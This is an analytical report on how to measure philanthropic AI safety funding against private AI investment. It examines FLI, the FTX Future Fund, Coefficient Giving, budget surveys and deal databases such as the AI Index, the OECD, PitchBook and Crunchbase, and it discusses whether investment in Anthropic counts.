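| Value on arrival | $665.9 million | $709 million |
| Value after losses in 2021 | $542.3 million | $586 million |
| Value after losses in 2021 and 2022 | $391.5 million | $435 million |
| FLI's total spending in 2021 | $16.1 million | $60 million |
| The same, without the two largest grants | $2.8 million | $46 million |

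The total at face value is about 12 times the total based on FLI's spending. It would still be more than six times as large even if other donors gave $100 million in 2021. The choice between face value and realized value changes the total by less than half.

Counting FLI's spending comes much closer to what Buterin's gift paid for in a given year than counting the whole gift in 2021, although it includes work on other risks and omits grants that Lightcone makes directly. Counting the gift in 2021 is also defensible, since Buterin gave up the money that year without conditions. But he gave it to an organization with several causes and expected it to raise $25 million at most, so it is hard to describe $665.9 million as his commitment to AI safety.

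Excluding all of its 2022 grants and the $6.5 million transfer of 2023, FLI itself spent about $96 million from 2021 to 2025. That is less than a fifth of the $542.3 million, and FLI spent nearly half of it in 2025. Much of the rest is probably still invested. Kindora lists Lightcone's assets as $174.4 million, apparently at the end of 2024, up from $147.7 million two years earlier. The choice of method therefore also affects the trend after 2023. Counting the gift at face value produces an enormous peak in 2021 and an apparent collapse afterwards, while counting it as FLI spends it makes safety funding grow fastest in 2025.

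### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund was the charitable arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. It started in February 2022 and closed that November, when FTX went bankrupt. (FTX also owned a stake in Anthropic, but that was an investment.) McAleese estimates from the fund's grant database that it gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August, including about $20 million by June. For comparison, SFF's announced rounds for all causes came to $18.1 million that year.

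The largest grant he lists is $5 million to the nonprofit Ought for building Elicit, an AI research assistant. Others include $1.5 million to Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, for research on alignment theory, and $250,000 for a survey on when AI will exceed human performance. It is debatable whether a research assistant counts as safety work, and without the Ought grant the estimate falls to $27 million.

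McAleese stops at 1 August because FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and recipients had to return many donations received after 11 August. US bankruptcy law allows a failed company's estate to reclaim many payments made in the 90 days before the filing, and sometimes older ones. The rule is meant to stop a failing company from paying some people in full while others get little. A charity that did nothing wrong can face such a claim, and may have already spent the money on salaries.

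Three different amounts can therefore describe the same grant. Suppose the fund promised a laboratory $3 million in 2022, in three equal payments. The laboratory received $1 million in May and $1 million in September, and the fund closed before the last payment. The estate then recovered the September payment. A database of awards would show the $3 million promised, although the fund paid $2 million and the laboratory kept only $1 million.

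McAleese's $32 million figure is an estimate of what the fund promised, and he warns that it may be too high if many grants went unpaid. His cutoff excludes awards made just before the bankruptcy, but not late payments on earlier awards. For example, a grant approved in July and paid in September is in his total even though the estate could reclaim the money. This problem is most likely to affect the roughly $12 million that the fund added between June and August, but some of the earlier $20 million may also have been paid in later installments.

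Even the money that recipients kept may have funded little work in 2022. A cautious charity that expected a claim would have left the money in the bank until the claim was settled, which could take years. In a spending series, that money belongs to the year the charity spent it, and returned money doesn't count. A commitment series can include the $32 million for 2022 as an upper limit, with a note that recipients probably kept less. FTX's collapse also affected how much safety groups could raise in later years.

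## Recipients' budgets and funders' own totals

Estimates of safety funding can come from grant lists, the budgets of the organizations that do the work, or funders' own stated totals. Budgets give lower figures than grant lists for the early years. Funders' stated totals for recent years are much higher than those from grant lists, and the gap for the largest funder in 2024 is more than $100 million.

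### What safety organizations spent from 2014 to 2017

Sebastian Farquhar counted budgets in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which first appeared on the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog. He included organizations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. If only some of an organization's projects fitted, he counted a share of its budget. He left out near-term policy work, as well as computer science research on topics like verification, which may make AI safer but which people mostly do for other reasons. He tried to assign money to the time when the work took place, so his figures measure spending rather than commitments.

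| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safety spending | $1.75 million | $3.28 million | $6.56 million | $9.09 million or $10.5 million |
| Spending by companies | $0 | $0.70 million | $1.60 million | $2.10 million |
| The rest | $1.75 million | $2.58 million | $4.96 million | $6.99 million or $8.40 million |

The last row, which subtracts the companies' spending, is the one to compare with private investment. Total spending grew by 87% in 2015, but spending outside companies grew by 47%. In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI did nearly all the safety work. By 2016 more than 50 organizations had safety programs, though most of these must have been tiny, since their average spending was about $130,000.

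Farquhar's company figures are very rough. He guessed how much time researchers spent on safety and assumed each full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. At that rate, $1.6 million would pay for a little over five researchers for all of 2016. But he thought Google DeepMind had only three or four at the end of the year, most of them new, and OpenAI and Google Brain had perhaps one each, so the $1.6 million may be too high. He also warned that a researcher who leaves a nonprofit for a company can cost about ten times as much without doing more work. Excluding the companies' spending removes most of this distortion. It also excludes OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit, but on Farquhar's assumptions OpenAI's safety work cost at most $450,000.

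Farquhar gave two totals for 2017, $9.09 million in his table and $10.5 million in his charts. Most of the difference is $1 million that he assumed, only in the charts, for the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organization whose budget he did not have. The $9 million cited earlier for the whole field in 2017 is the lower total. It is a forecast from February 2017, eight months before Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI its three-year grant, so it doesn't measure what organizations spent that year. Farquhar also wrote that budgets for AI strategy research grew by about 20% in 2016, but in his table they rose from $0.93 million to $1.50 million, or 61%.

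The biggest timing assumption concerns Musk's gift to FLI. Farquhar assumed that the researchers FLI funded spent none of the money in 2015, so the gift adds nothing to that year's total. He assumed they spent 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the remaining 32% later. He based this schedule on combined data for all the grants and allowed several months for university bureaucracy.

Applying Farquhar's percentages to the full $10 million would be wrong, because it would put $3.7 million into 2016, when all spending outside companies grew by only $2.4 million. FLI probably hadn't yet awarded all the money, or Farquhar didn't count all the grants as safety work.

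### The estimates for 2019 and 2020

The estimate of about $40 million for 2019 is mostly a three-year average of awards, not one year's spending. In *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), 80,000 Hours used Open Philanthropy's grants database to average the grants to each cause over 2017 to 2019, with minor adjustments. It then guessed that other donors gave $30 million a year to causes concerned with the long-term future and to building the effective altruism movement, and divided this among the causes based on its impressions.

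Averaging smooths out multi-year grants, but the period includes the $30 million grant to OpenAI, which adds $10 million a year to a simple average. Unless one of the adjustments removed it, that grant accounts for a quarter of the $40 million estimate, which would be about $30 million without it.

80,000 Hours also gives a larger figure of $83 million, which adds the labor of about 430 people working on AI, valued at $100,000 each. This isn't a funding total. Many of those people probably received salaries from the grants in the $40 million figure, and the author thought the value of $100,000 per person could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

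Toby Ord's range of $10 million to $50 million for 2020 adds little new evidence, because it is a projection from Farquhar's study, according to an endnote in Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*. The range is also wide enough to fit nearly any plausible history of the field. Measured from Farquhar's forecast for 2017, the bottom implies almost no growth over three years, and the top implies growth of roughly 70% a year.

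Our World in Data compares Ord's range with $153 billion of corporate AI investment in 2020 and concludes that investment was more than 2,000 times as large. The ratio is about 3,000 at the top of Ord's range and 15,000 at the bottom, so the statement is correct but cautious. The investment figure includes acquisitions as well as private investment, while Ord's range covers only work on the alignment problem. Both choices make the gap look larger than it would if private investment were compared with all safety funding.

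### One day of spending by AI companies

A more recent count of budgets accompanied the *State of AI Report 2025* (2025), the investment firm Air Street Capital's yearly survey of AI research, business and politics. In the report's launch essay, Air Street Press (2025) puts the 2025 spending of 11 major US safety organizations at $133 million and says this is less than leading AI companies "burn in a day".

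The survey's claim is true only if the companies spend more than $48.5 billion a year, or $133 million a day. Its summary makes clear that this means the combined spending of the leading companies. At that rate, the $40 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2025 would last about ten months.

Whether the companies passed $48.5 billion depends on what "burn" means and which companies count, and the launch essay specifies neither. Investors normally use the word for the cash a company spends beyond its revenue. By that definition, it is doubtful that independent companies like OpenAI and Anthropic alone burned a combined $48.5 billion. The total is plausible if "burn" means all spending, including the data centers that Google and Meta build.

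Comparing a year with a day also makes the gap sound larger than a percentage would. One day is 0.27% of a year, so the claim is that the 11 organizations' budgets were less than 0.27% of the companies' spending, which is not unusual for this kind of comparison.

The $133 million is more useful by itself, as a partial count of recipients' budgets. It leaves out organizations in other countries, most university research and people who work on individual grants. It is also a forecast, since Air Street published it in October 2025 with almost three months of the year left. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a review of the survey, notes that Nathan Benaich, the investor who leads the survey, acknowledges conflicts of interest without specifying them. It isn't obvious which way these would bias a figure for safety budgets. The launch essay calls the budgets "anemic", a word that an investor trying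 to play down the need for safety work would be unlikely to use.

### Coefficient Giving's own totals

In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving reports committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding". Field-building means training people and supporting new organizations. Coefficient Giving committed another $30 million to biosecurity in 2024 and another $65 million in 2025.

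Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives the technical part alone, which makes it possible to work out the rest by subtraction.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $46 million | $157 million | 241% |
| Security, field-building and anything else in the total | $122 million | $194 million | 59% |
| Total | $168 million | $351 million | 109% |

The subtraction assumes that the two documents define technical safety the same way. The $46 million is at least close to the "roughly $50 million" for 2024 that Berger, who also wrote the 2025 letter, gave a year earlier. If the assumption holds, technical research received only about a quarter of the AI money in 2024. Using technical grants to represent the whole program would then leave out most of its 2024 funding and greatly exaggerate its growth in 2025.

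It is unclear whether the totals include policy work. The description doesn't mention it, although the same article refers to the organization's AI policy program in Washington. If policy grants are separate, Coefficient Giving's funding for AI safety, including policy, was higher than the totals of $168 million and $351 million.

The totals probably include some money from donors other than Good Ventures, but neither document gives the amount for AI. Across all causes, these donors supplied more than $200 million of the $1 billion or more that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. Adding the amounts these donors report to Coefficient Giving's total could count the same gifts twice.

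For 2026, Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to the same AI work, including $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. Such forecasts can change quickly. In March 2026, it had warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might instead help create organizations that could use more money later.

The 2026 figure also includes grants that cover several years, such as $68 million for Epoch AI over three years and more than $70 million for the research laboratory Redwood Research over two. The largest grant, $160 million, goes to Resolution, a new alignment research organization that can hardly spend that much in its first few months. A series based on recipients' budgets would place much of this money in 2027 or later.

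Outsiders cannot check these totals grant by grant because the published database is incomplete. Coefficient Giving also has reasons to emphasize growth, since both documents advertise jobs and one invites people to propose new organizations. But it would find it hard to overstate its commitments by much, because its grantees, staff and main donor know many of the real amounts. Its totals are probably better evidence of its giving than a sum of the published grants.

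### Adding the other funders in 2025

The 2026 funder bulletin gives estimates for most of the other large donors. Its compiler says the numbers are best guesses based on public information and warns that some money appears in more than one row.

| Funder | 2025 | Problem with adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | Its own total is $351 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | Mostly other donors' money, which may appear elsewhere |
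| SFF | $35 million | Covers all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | A rough estimate |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | The announced size of a program |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $10 million | A third of the money it raised over three years |
| Manifund | $6 million | Passes on money from other funders |
| LTFF | $3 million | A guess, and partly money from larger funders |
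| Total | $554 million | |

Longview advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. A team member reported that it directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit whose interests include cooperation between AI systems and the welfare of AI systems, though most definitions of AI safety exclude AI welfare. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, mostly funds other kinds of science.

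The Tactical Opportunities Fund pools money from several donors for urgent projects. It makes some of its grants through Manifund, an online platform where individual grantmakers choose projects, so the same dollar can appear in both rows. Coefficient Giving's grants can also be counted twice when the recipient makes grants. BlueDot Impact, which Coefficient Giving supports, began making grants in 2026, so this overlap does not affect the 2025 figures.

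The $400 million for Coefficient Giving is the sum of the public grants from two of its funds, Navigating Transformative AI and Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities. This is $49 million more than the organization's own total, possibly because the second fund supports some work unrelated to AI or because the organization's total leaves out policy. Even the larger sum seems to miss many grants. The bulletin counts 226 grants in all, but Coefficient Giving reports more than 200 for technical safety alone, which would leave fewer than 26 for policy and field-building.

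The total falls from $554 million to $499 million if we use Coefficient Giving's own figure and count only the $29.4 million of SFF's grants that went to AI. Correcting for the overlaps could lower it further. If all the money from the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Manifund and the LTFF came from funders already in the table, the total would be $480 million. If the same were true of Longview, it would be $420 million. The assumption about Longview is extreme, because Longview advises donors independently of Coefficient Giving.

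The bulletin also leaves out FLI, which spent $46.2 million in 2025. Including it brings the 2025 total to roughly $470 million to $550 million. This range still mixes commitments with spending, includes some of FLI's and Macroscopic's work on other issues, and omits donors who publish nothing. Coefficient Giving's $351 million makes up 64% to 75% of the total, so the choice of figure for Coefficient Giving matters more than errors in the smaller rows.

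### Why the figures for 2024 differ so much

For 2024 there are several defensible figures, and the largest is more than 20 times the smallest.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $28 million | Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants published by October |
| $46 million | Its technical safety grants for the full year, by its own count |
| $63.6 million | Its published grants under the AI label, as McAleese counted them |
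| $168 million | Its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building |
| $450 million to $750 million | All philanthropic funding, working backwards from a comparison with climate giving |

The first figure comes from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, whose author filtered the grants database by the AI label, removed policy grants and sorted the rest into categories based mainly on their names. By this analysis, 68% of the $28 million went to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do. Funding for all other technical work was on track to reach $10.8 million in 2024, down from $43.4 million in 2023 and $62.1 million in 2022.

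The $10.8 million appears to be the total for ten months scaled up to twelve. Scaling the whole $28 million the same way gives about $34 million, $12 million less than Coefficient Giving later reported. Some grants must have come late in the year, reached the database slowly, or been classified differently by the author. The fall in other technical work may well be real but was probably smaller than the analysis suggests.

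Grants added late to the database explain only part of the $104 million gap between McAleese's figure and Coefficient Giving's own. Coefficient Giving counted only $46 million of technical grants in 2024, so even if the database had contained none of them in January 2025, at least $58 million of the gap would have to come from security, field-building and other work.

Much of the gap is probably field-building, which McAleese's filter missed. Money from other donors may account for some of the rest, perhaps $25 million if they provided 15% of Open Philanthropy's AI funding, as they did of its funds overall. Berger also mentions several grants for AI information security, such as protecting models from theft, but gives no total. The gap can't be divided exactly among these causes.

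The $63.6 million and $168 million figures therefore differ mostly in scope. The $168 million figure better fits a definition of AI safety funding that includes training new researchers. The $63.6 million figure is still useful for comparing Open Philanthropy's funding with earlier years, as long as the label and the delay in publishing grants stayed about the same.

The highest range has much weaker support. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) put philanthropic giving to reduce climate risks at about $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, and estimated that this was about 20 times the philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024. The article states no total for AI, but dividing by 20 gives $450 million to $750 million. The multiple is approximate, and if it was really between 15 and 25, the range widens to $360 million to $1 billion.

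Known donors' totals fall well short of $450 million. Open Philanthropy's $168 million, SFF's roughly $28 million, the LTFF's $4 million, FLI's $17.4 million of spending and about $10 million from the Tactical Opportunities Fund add up to $227 million. Longview's 2025 figure was more than twice its 2024 figure, which puts the 2024 figure below about $30 million. Including it raises the sum to at most $257 million, so at least $190 million would have to come from other sources.

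Some of the money missing from the known total of $257 million may exist. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 individual donors who give significant amounts to AI safety, and their gifts may not appear on any list. The article is also meant to attract new donors, which is a reason to make AI safety look neglected. Climate giving would be 35 to 58 times the known total, a much more striking comparison than the article's multiple of 20. The choice of the smaller multiple suggests knowledge of other money or a broader definition of the field.

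Two facts suggest that the 2024 total was near the bottom of the range or below it. The article describes Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as a "concentrated share" of funding, but their $168 million would be only 22% of $750 million, compared with 37% of $450 million. A high figure for 2024 is also hard to reconcile with the total for 2025. Coefficient Giving's commitments grew by $183 million in 2025, yet the known total for that year is only $470 million to $550 million. If giving had already reached $750 million in 2024, either other donors cut back sharply in 2025 or most of their money is missing from the 2025 count. The second explanation is more likely, but it would mean that the two years' totals measure different things.

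The choice of figure matters most for the trend. Coefficient Giving's statement begins in 2024, and the only comparable figure for 2023 is the $46 million that McAleese counted from the database. Comparing that with the $168 million for 2024 would show giving more than tripling in a year, mainly because the 2024 figure includes more kinds of work. The database alone shows growth of 38%. If it captured the same share of grants in both years, a rough estimate of the wider total for 2023 is $122 million, which can be compared with the 2024 figure without counting a change of method as growth in giving.

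## Private AI investment as recorded in deal databases

Figures for private AI investment come from data firms that record companies' fundraising deals and decide which companies to classify as AI. For 2025, four widely used counts range from $202 billion to $345 billion. They also show different growth since 2023, so how much safety funding would have had to grow to keep pace depends on which count is used.

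### How Quid counts investment

Quid, the firm that supplies the AI Index's figures, has profiles of more than 8 million companies. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Kariuki, 2025), Quid takes deal records from the financial database Capital IQ and fills gaps with data from Crunchbase, a database of startups. It then searches companies' descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". It keeps the companies that have raised more than $1.5 million over about the past decade and adds up their deals by year. The threshold applies to a company's total, so a $500,000 round counts if the company's other rounds bring its total above $1.5 million.

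A keyword search also finds companies that few people would call AI developers. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) lists $2.54 billion for GAC Aion, a Chinese electric car maker, as the largest private AI deal of 2022. It also lists $1.5 billion for Uali, an Argentine drone company, among the five largest. That matches the amount listed for the American weapons maker Anduril and is nearly all of the $1.52 billion recorded for Argentina that year. The Uali figure may be an error, such as millions entered as billions, which would have inflated the 2022 world total by less than 2%.

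Quid sorts deals into four types, which together make up corporate AI investment. In a private investment, a company raises money by selling newly issued shares or debt to a chosen group of investors. In an acquisition, a buyer takes over more than half of a company's existing ownership, and in a minority stake deal it takes less than half. In a public offering, a company sells shares on a stock exchange.

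The private figure excludes public-sector funding, as well as listed companies, internal research and capital expenditure, according to Our World in Data's *Private investment in AI by region* (2026). The exclusion of public funding matters most for China, where the government invests through "guidance funds", which are meant to both earn a return and serve the state's priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Quid's total for private AI investment in China from 2013 to 2025 is smaller, at $131.8 billion.

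Companies' spending on their own AI projects may be larger still. OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* mentions an experimental estimate that AI-related investment in the European Union, including what companies and governments spent internally, could have reached €294 billion in 2023. That is more than twice the venture capital that AI companies raised worldwide that year.

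### The series from 2015 to 2025

The table gives both AI Index totals in billions of dollars, unadjusted for inflation.

| Year | Private AI investment | Corporate AI investment |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 13.35 | 25.43 |
| 2016 | 17.13 | 33.82 |
| 2017 | 25.72 | 53.72 |
| 2018 | 43.10 | 79.62 |
| 2019 | 58.18 | 103.27 |
| 2020 | 73.79 | 221.87 |
| 2021 | 145.40 | 360.73 |
| 2022 | 113.01 | 253.25 |
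| 2023 | 104.34 | 201.00 |
| 2024 | 151.48 | 253.02 |
| 2025 | 344.66 | 581.69 |

All the figures are from the 2026 edition except private investment in 2015 and 2016, which come from the chart in the 2023 edition because the 2026 chart does not label them. The corporate totals for those two years are the same in both editions, so the private figures probably haven't changed either. The growth rates that Stanford HAI gives for private investment, 44.5% in 2024 and 127.5% in 2025, match the chart labels, allowing for a small later revision to the 2024 figure.

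Private AI investment grew nearly 26-fold in ten years, but it fell in both 2022 and 2023, so growth measured from 2023 starts from a low point. Investment in 2025 was 3.3 times its 2023 level but only 2.4 times its 2021 level.

The corporate total is easily mistaken for private investment. Dividing safety funding by the 2025 corporate total of $581.69 billion, instead of private investment of $344.66 billion, makes the ratio 41% too low. The size of the error varies by year because the corporate total was three times private investment in 2020 and 1.7 times in 2025. The 2025 edition of the AI Index confuses the two in a headline about private investment growing 26% to a record high. The corporate total grew 26% but was still far below its 2021 peak, while private investment grew 44.5% to a record.

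Acquisitions totaled $214.4 billion in 2025, or 90% of the gap between the two totals. Some of the acquired companies have only a loose connection to AI. The two largest deals of 2022 were $19.8 billion for Nuance, which makes speech recognition software, and $17.2 billion for Citrix, which sells software for remote work. Together they made up 44% of the value of that year's acquisitions as first reported.

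People worried about severe risks from advanced AI might reasonably compare safety funding with a narrower figure than total private investment. In 2025, $143.2 billion of that investment went to companies working on AI infrastructure, models, research and governance, the category closest to building advanced AI. The rest went to companies in areas such as health care, cybersecurity, retail and education. Counting only the $143.2 billion would make the ratio of safety funding to investment 2.4 times as high. But the category is loose, and Stanford HAI warns against reading it as a precise measure of any of its parts. Because it includes governance, it could even include a company that sells safety tools.

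### How the figures change between editions

Stanford HAI publishes a new edition of the AI Index each spring and may revise the figures for earlier years. This table shows private investment, in billions of dollars, as reported in five successive editions. The 2021 figure in the first column comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022), which described it as more than double the 2020 total.

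| Year of investment | 2022 edition | 2023 edition | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | under 46.8 | 61.61 | 64.02 | 73.79 | 73.79 |
| 2021 | 93.5 | 125.36 | 132.36 | 145.40 | 145.40 |
| 2022 | | 91.86 | 103.40 | 113.01 | 113.01 |
| 2023 | | | 95.99 | 104.34 | 104.34 |
| 2024 | | | | 150.79 | 151.48 |

Every revision in the table is upward. The figure for 2021 rose by 56% over three years. Kariuki explains that Quid keeps adding companies to its database, which can raise the total for past years. Past totals probably also rise when a company passes the $1.5 million threshold, because its earlier, smaller rounds then count, and when a company starts describing itself as an AI business, because deals from before it used the term may then count too. Many more companies have had reason to describe themselves this way since ChatGPT came out in late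 2022.

Comparing figures from different editions of the AI Index can make a fall in investment look like a rise. The editions that first reported each year's figure give $91.86 billion for 2022 and $95.99 billion for 2023, an increase of 4%. But Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gives $103.4 billion for 2022, which means investment fell by 7% in 2023. Later editions show a fall of 8%. Yearly comparisons should therefore use figures from a single edition wherever possible.

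The corporate total changes even more between editions. The 2021 edition put it at $67.9 billion for 2020, according to The National's *5 takeaways from Stanford's new AI Index* (2021). The 2026 edition puts it at $221.87 billion, more than three times as much. Since the 2023 edition, the corporate total for 2020 has risen by 51% and the private figure by 20%.

Figures for parts of the market can also change between editions. The 2025 edition put private investment in generative AI at $33.9 billion in 2024. The 2026 edition gives $170.9 billion for 2025 and reports growth of over 200%, but growth from $33.9 billion would be about 400%. Stanford HAI has probably raised the 2024 figure, to between $43 billion and $57 billion if growth was between 200% and 300%.

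The 2025 figure of $344.66 billion has not yet been revised. The figures for 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2024 rose by 34%, 13%, 9% and less than 1%, respectively, in the year after publication. If this pattern continues, the 2025 figure will change little. Even a 10% increase, to $379 billion, would be smaller than the differences between databases.

### Other databases for 2016 and 2025

The most widely cited figures in 2016 were much lower than the AI Index's $17.13 billion for that year. AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* (2017) reports that CB Insights counted 658 deals worth about $5 billion. Venture Scanner, another database, recorded about $9.9 billion. The AI Index figure is more than three times the CB Insights figure, so choosing one over the other would change the 2016 ratio between philanthropic AI safety funding and private AI investment by the same factor.

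Part of the gap comes from what each firm counted. CB Insights included sales of shares and convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. It left out startups that make robots or virtual reality equipment, which it counted separately. Quid includes ordinary debt as well and doesn't exclude those startups. Quid's figure also reflects several more years of adding companies, whereas CB Insights published its figure within weeks of the end of 2016.

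CB Insights used a fairly loose definition of AI. The largest deal it highlighted for 2015 was $325 million for Avant, a company that used machine learning to make personal loans. CB Insights (2016) reported in June that AI companies had raised nearly $1.5 billion so far that year, a pace that would have led to about $3.3 billion by December. The later total for 2016 was $5 billion, so either investment sped up sharply or the firm added deals it had missed.

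There are at least three alternatives to the AI Index for 2025. The OECD uses data from the firm Preqin. PitchBook's total appears in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a digest of market data from the bank MUFG. The third is from Crunchbase.

| Source of the count | 2025 total | Main scope |
|---|---|---|
| AI Index, from Quid | $344.7 billion | Private sales of new shares and debt |
| OECD, from Preqin | $258.7 billion | Venture capital |
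| PitchBook | $244 billion | Venture capital |
| Crunchbase | $202.3 billion | Startup funding |

The AI Index total is 70% higher than Crunchbase's, even though Quid uses Crunchbase as one of its sources. Quid recorded fewer deals than PitchBook in 2025 (5,505 private investments compared with 7,176 deals), but their average size was larger (about $63 million compared with $34 million). The most likely explanation for the higher total is that Quid includes large debt and private equity deals that a count of venture capital leaves out. Lenders expect repayment with interest and usually get no share of the company, but an AI company can spend borrowed money on chips and staff just as it spends investors' money.

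Debt is also one of the main differences between the AI Index and the count by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence (estimated)* (2025) describes this count, which uses Crunchbase and excludes debt and grants. Where a deal's value is undisclosed, the center uses the median of similar deals. In Quid's data, 324 of the deals in 2025 have no disclosed value, and Stanford HAI leaves them out of its average deal size. Even if each was worth $5 million, the median for AI deals in the OECD data, they would add only $1.6 billion.

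Databases also differ in which companies they classify as generative AI. The OECD counts $35.3 billion of venture capital for such companies in 2025, about a fifth of the AI Index figure. OpenAI alone raised $40 billion in one round that year, so the OECD must have put at least part of that round in another category or left it out. A ratio based on "generative AI investment" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which database it uses.

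The trend after 2023 is the most important difference for the comparison with safety funding.

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | Growth since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index | $145.4 billion | $104.3 billion | $344.7 billion | 230% |
| OECD | $257.3 billion | $123.6 billion | $258.7 billion | 109% |

The AI Index shows investment reaching a record high in 2025, while the OECD's data show it only returning to its 2021 level. To keep pace with investment between 2023 and 2025, safety funding would have had to grow 3.3-fold by the AI Index's figures but only 2.1-fold by the OECD's.

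The OECD figure is higher than the AI Index figure in 2021 and 2023 but lower in 2025, so a wider definition in one of them can't explain the whole difference. The figures for the United States show the same reversal. A chart that MUFG reproduces from OECD data puts venture capital for American AI companies at $598 billion from 2012 to 2024, while Kariuki gives $471 billion of private investment from 2013 to 2024. But in 2025 the OECD counted $194 billion for the United States and the AI Index $286 billion. One possible reason is that AI companies borrowed much more in 2025, which would raise Quid's total but not the OECD's. The OECD also classifies companies partly by its own keyword analysis, which may count more of the companies that raised money in the 2021 boom.

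The AI Index is the more practical choice for a series that starts in 2015 because its figures go back that far, and the OECD series can serve as a check on how fast investment has grown recently. Neither is clearly better overall. The AI Index covers more kinds of financing, but the growth it shows since 2023 may partly reflect debt. The OECD series covers only venture capital, which is closer to what most people mean by investment in startups, but the OECD warns that its data provider often adds deals later, especially small ones.

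### A few very large deals

Very large deals also account for much of the growth in 2025. Stanford HAI gives the number of private AI deals in each size range.

| Size of deal | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Over $1 billion | 15 | 28 |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 20 | 30 |
| $100 million to $500 million | 146 | 286 |
| $50 million to $100 million | 197 | 373 |
| Under $50 million | 2,951 | 4,464 |
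| Undisclosed | 209 | 324 |

The report doesn't give the total value of each group, so these figures are rough estimates. If the 2025 deals in the four smaller ranges averaged $700 million, $200 million, $75 million and $10 million, going down the table, they would add up to about $151 billion. That would leave about $194 billion, or 56% of the year's total, for the 28 deals over $1 billion. If deals under $50 million averaged $15 million instead, that share would fall to 50%. On these assumptions, roughly half the money went to one deal in 200. The OECD found almost the same share for deals over $1 billion in its own data.

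OpenAI's $40 billion round accounts for 12% of private AI investment in 2025 and a fifth of the increase over 2024. Without it, investment would still have doubled, to about $305 billion, because the number of deals grew in every size range.

Databases record the largest deals differently. MUFG's digest shows that the four largest deals in PitchBook's data came to about $73 billion, or 30% of PitchBook's total. The five largest in the OECD's data came to nearly $63 billion, even though that figure includes one more deal, so the OECD must have omitted at least one of PitchBook's four or recorded it at a lower value. How a database records a few deals can therefore change its total by more than $10 billion, several times the roughly $3 billion that AI safety would receive if giving were 1% of private investment.

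Investment is also concentrated geographically. American companies received 83% of the 2025 total, and California companies alone received 63%. Colorado came second among the states with $19 billion, more than New York, probably because of one or two very large deals. A yearly total like this depends partly on whether a company closes its round in December or January.

### Investment in Anthropic by people worried about AI risk

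Some investors have put money into an AI company partly because they hoped it would make AI safer. The clearest case is Anthropic, which several former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 with a stated focus on safety. Jaan Tallinn, the main funder of SFF, led Anthropic's first large round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, led the next round, which raised $580 million in April 2022, about $500 million of it from FTX.

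Deal databases record these rounds as ordinary investment. The 2023 edition of the AI Index lists Anthropic's round among the five largest private AI deals in the United States in 2022, along with those of Anduril and Faire, an online marketplace for wholesale goods. Such lists do not distinguish investors who want a safer AI industry from those who want a profit.

At least Tallinn's money could arguably count as safety funding. He had spent years giving to organizations that work on AI risk, so it is reasonable to think safety was part of his reason for investing. If Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI counts as safety funding because of the donor's purpose, an investment made to support a safer company might count too.

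The main difference between an investment and a grant is that an investor owns something afterwards. Open Philanthropy's grant left it with nothing to sell, whereas FTX paid $500 million for shares in Anthropic that kept their value when FTX collapsed. The managers of the bankruptcy sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, more than twice what FTX had paid, and the money went towards repaying creditors. This report defines safety funding as money *given* to reduce severe risks, so it excludes FTX's investment.

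A compromise would be to count as a gift only the expected return an investor gave up because he cared about safety. This is sound in principle, but nobody has published what returns Tallinn expected in 2021. The later rise in Anthropic's value doesn't show what he expected, since a risky investment can turn out well even if the investor expected to lose money.

The classification affects the safety funding total far more than the investment total. Removing the $124 million from private AI investment would lower the 2021 total by less than 0.1%. Counting it as safety funding would almost quadruple that year's total from known donors, which was at least $43.5 million excluding Vitalik Buterin's gift to FLI. The effect would be even larger in 2022, when the $580 million round was more than 11 times the combined total of the FTX Future Fund's estimated safety grants and SFF's announced grants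 for all causes.

It would also be hard to decide which private investments to count as safety funding. Anthropic raised another $13 billion in a single round in September 2025, at a valuation of $183 billion. If a company's stated mission were enough, this round would count too, and it would be more than 20 times the highest estimate of philanthropic giving for that year. Using investors' motives as the test would require judging each investor separately in each round.

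Counting all of these rounds as investment avoids such judgments, but it excludes from safety funding money that some investors probably saw as a contribution to safety. Some of that money may count as safety funding later. If Tallinn sells shares in Anthropic and gives the proceeds to safety groups, those gifts will count in the year he makes them.

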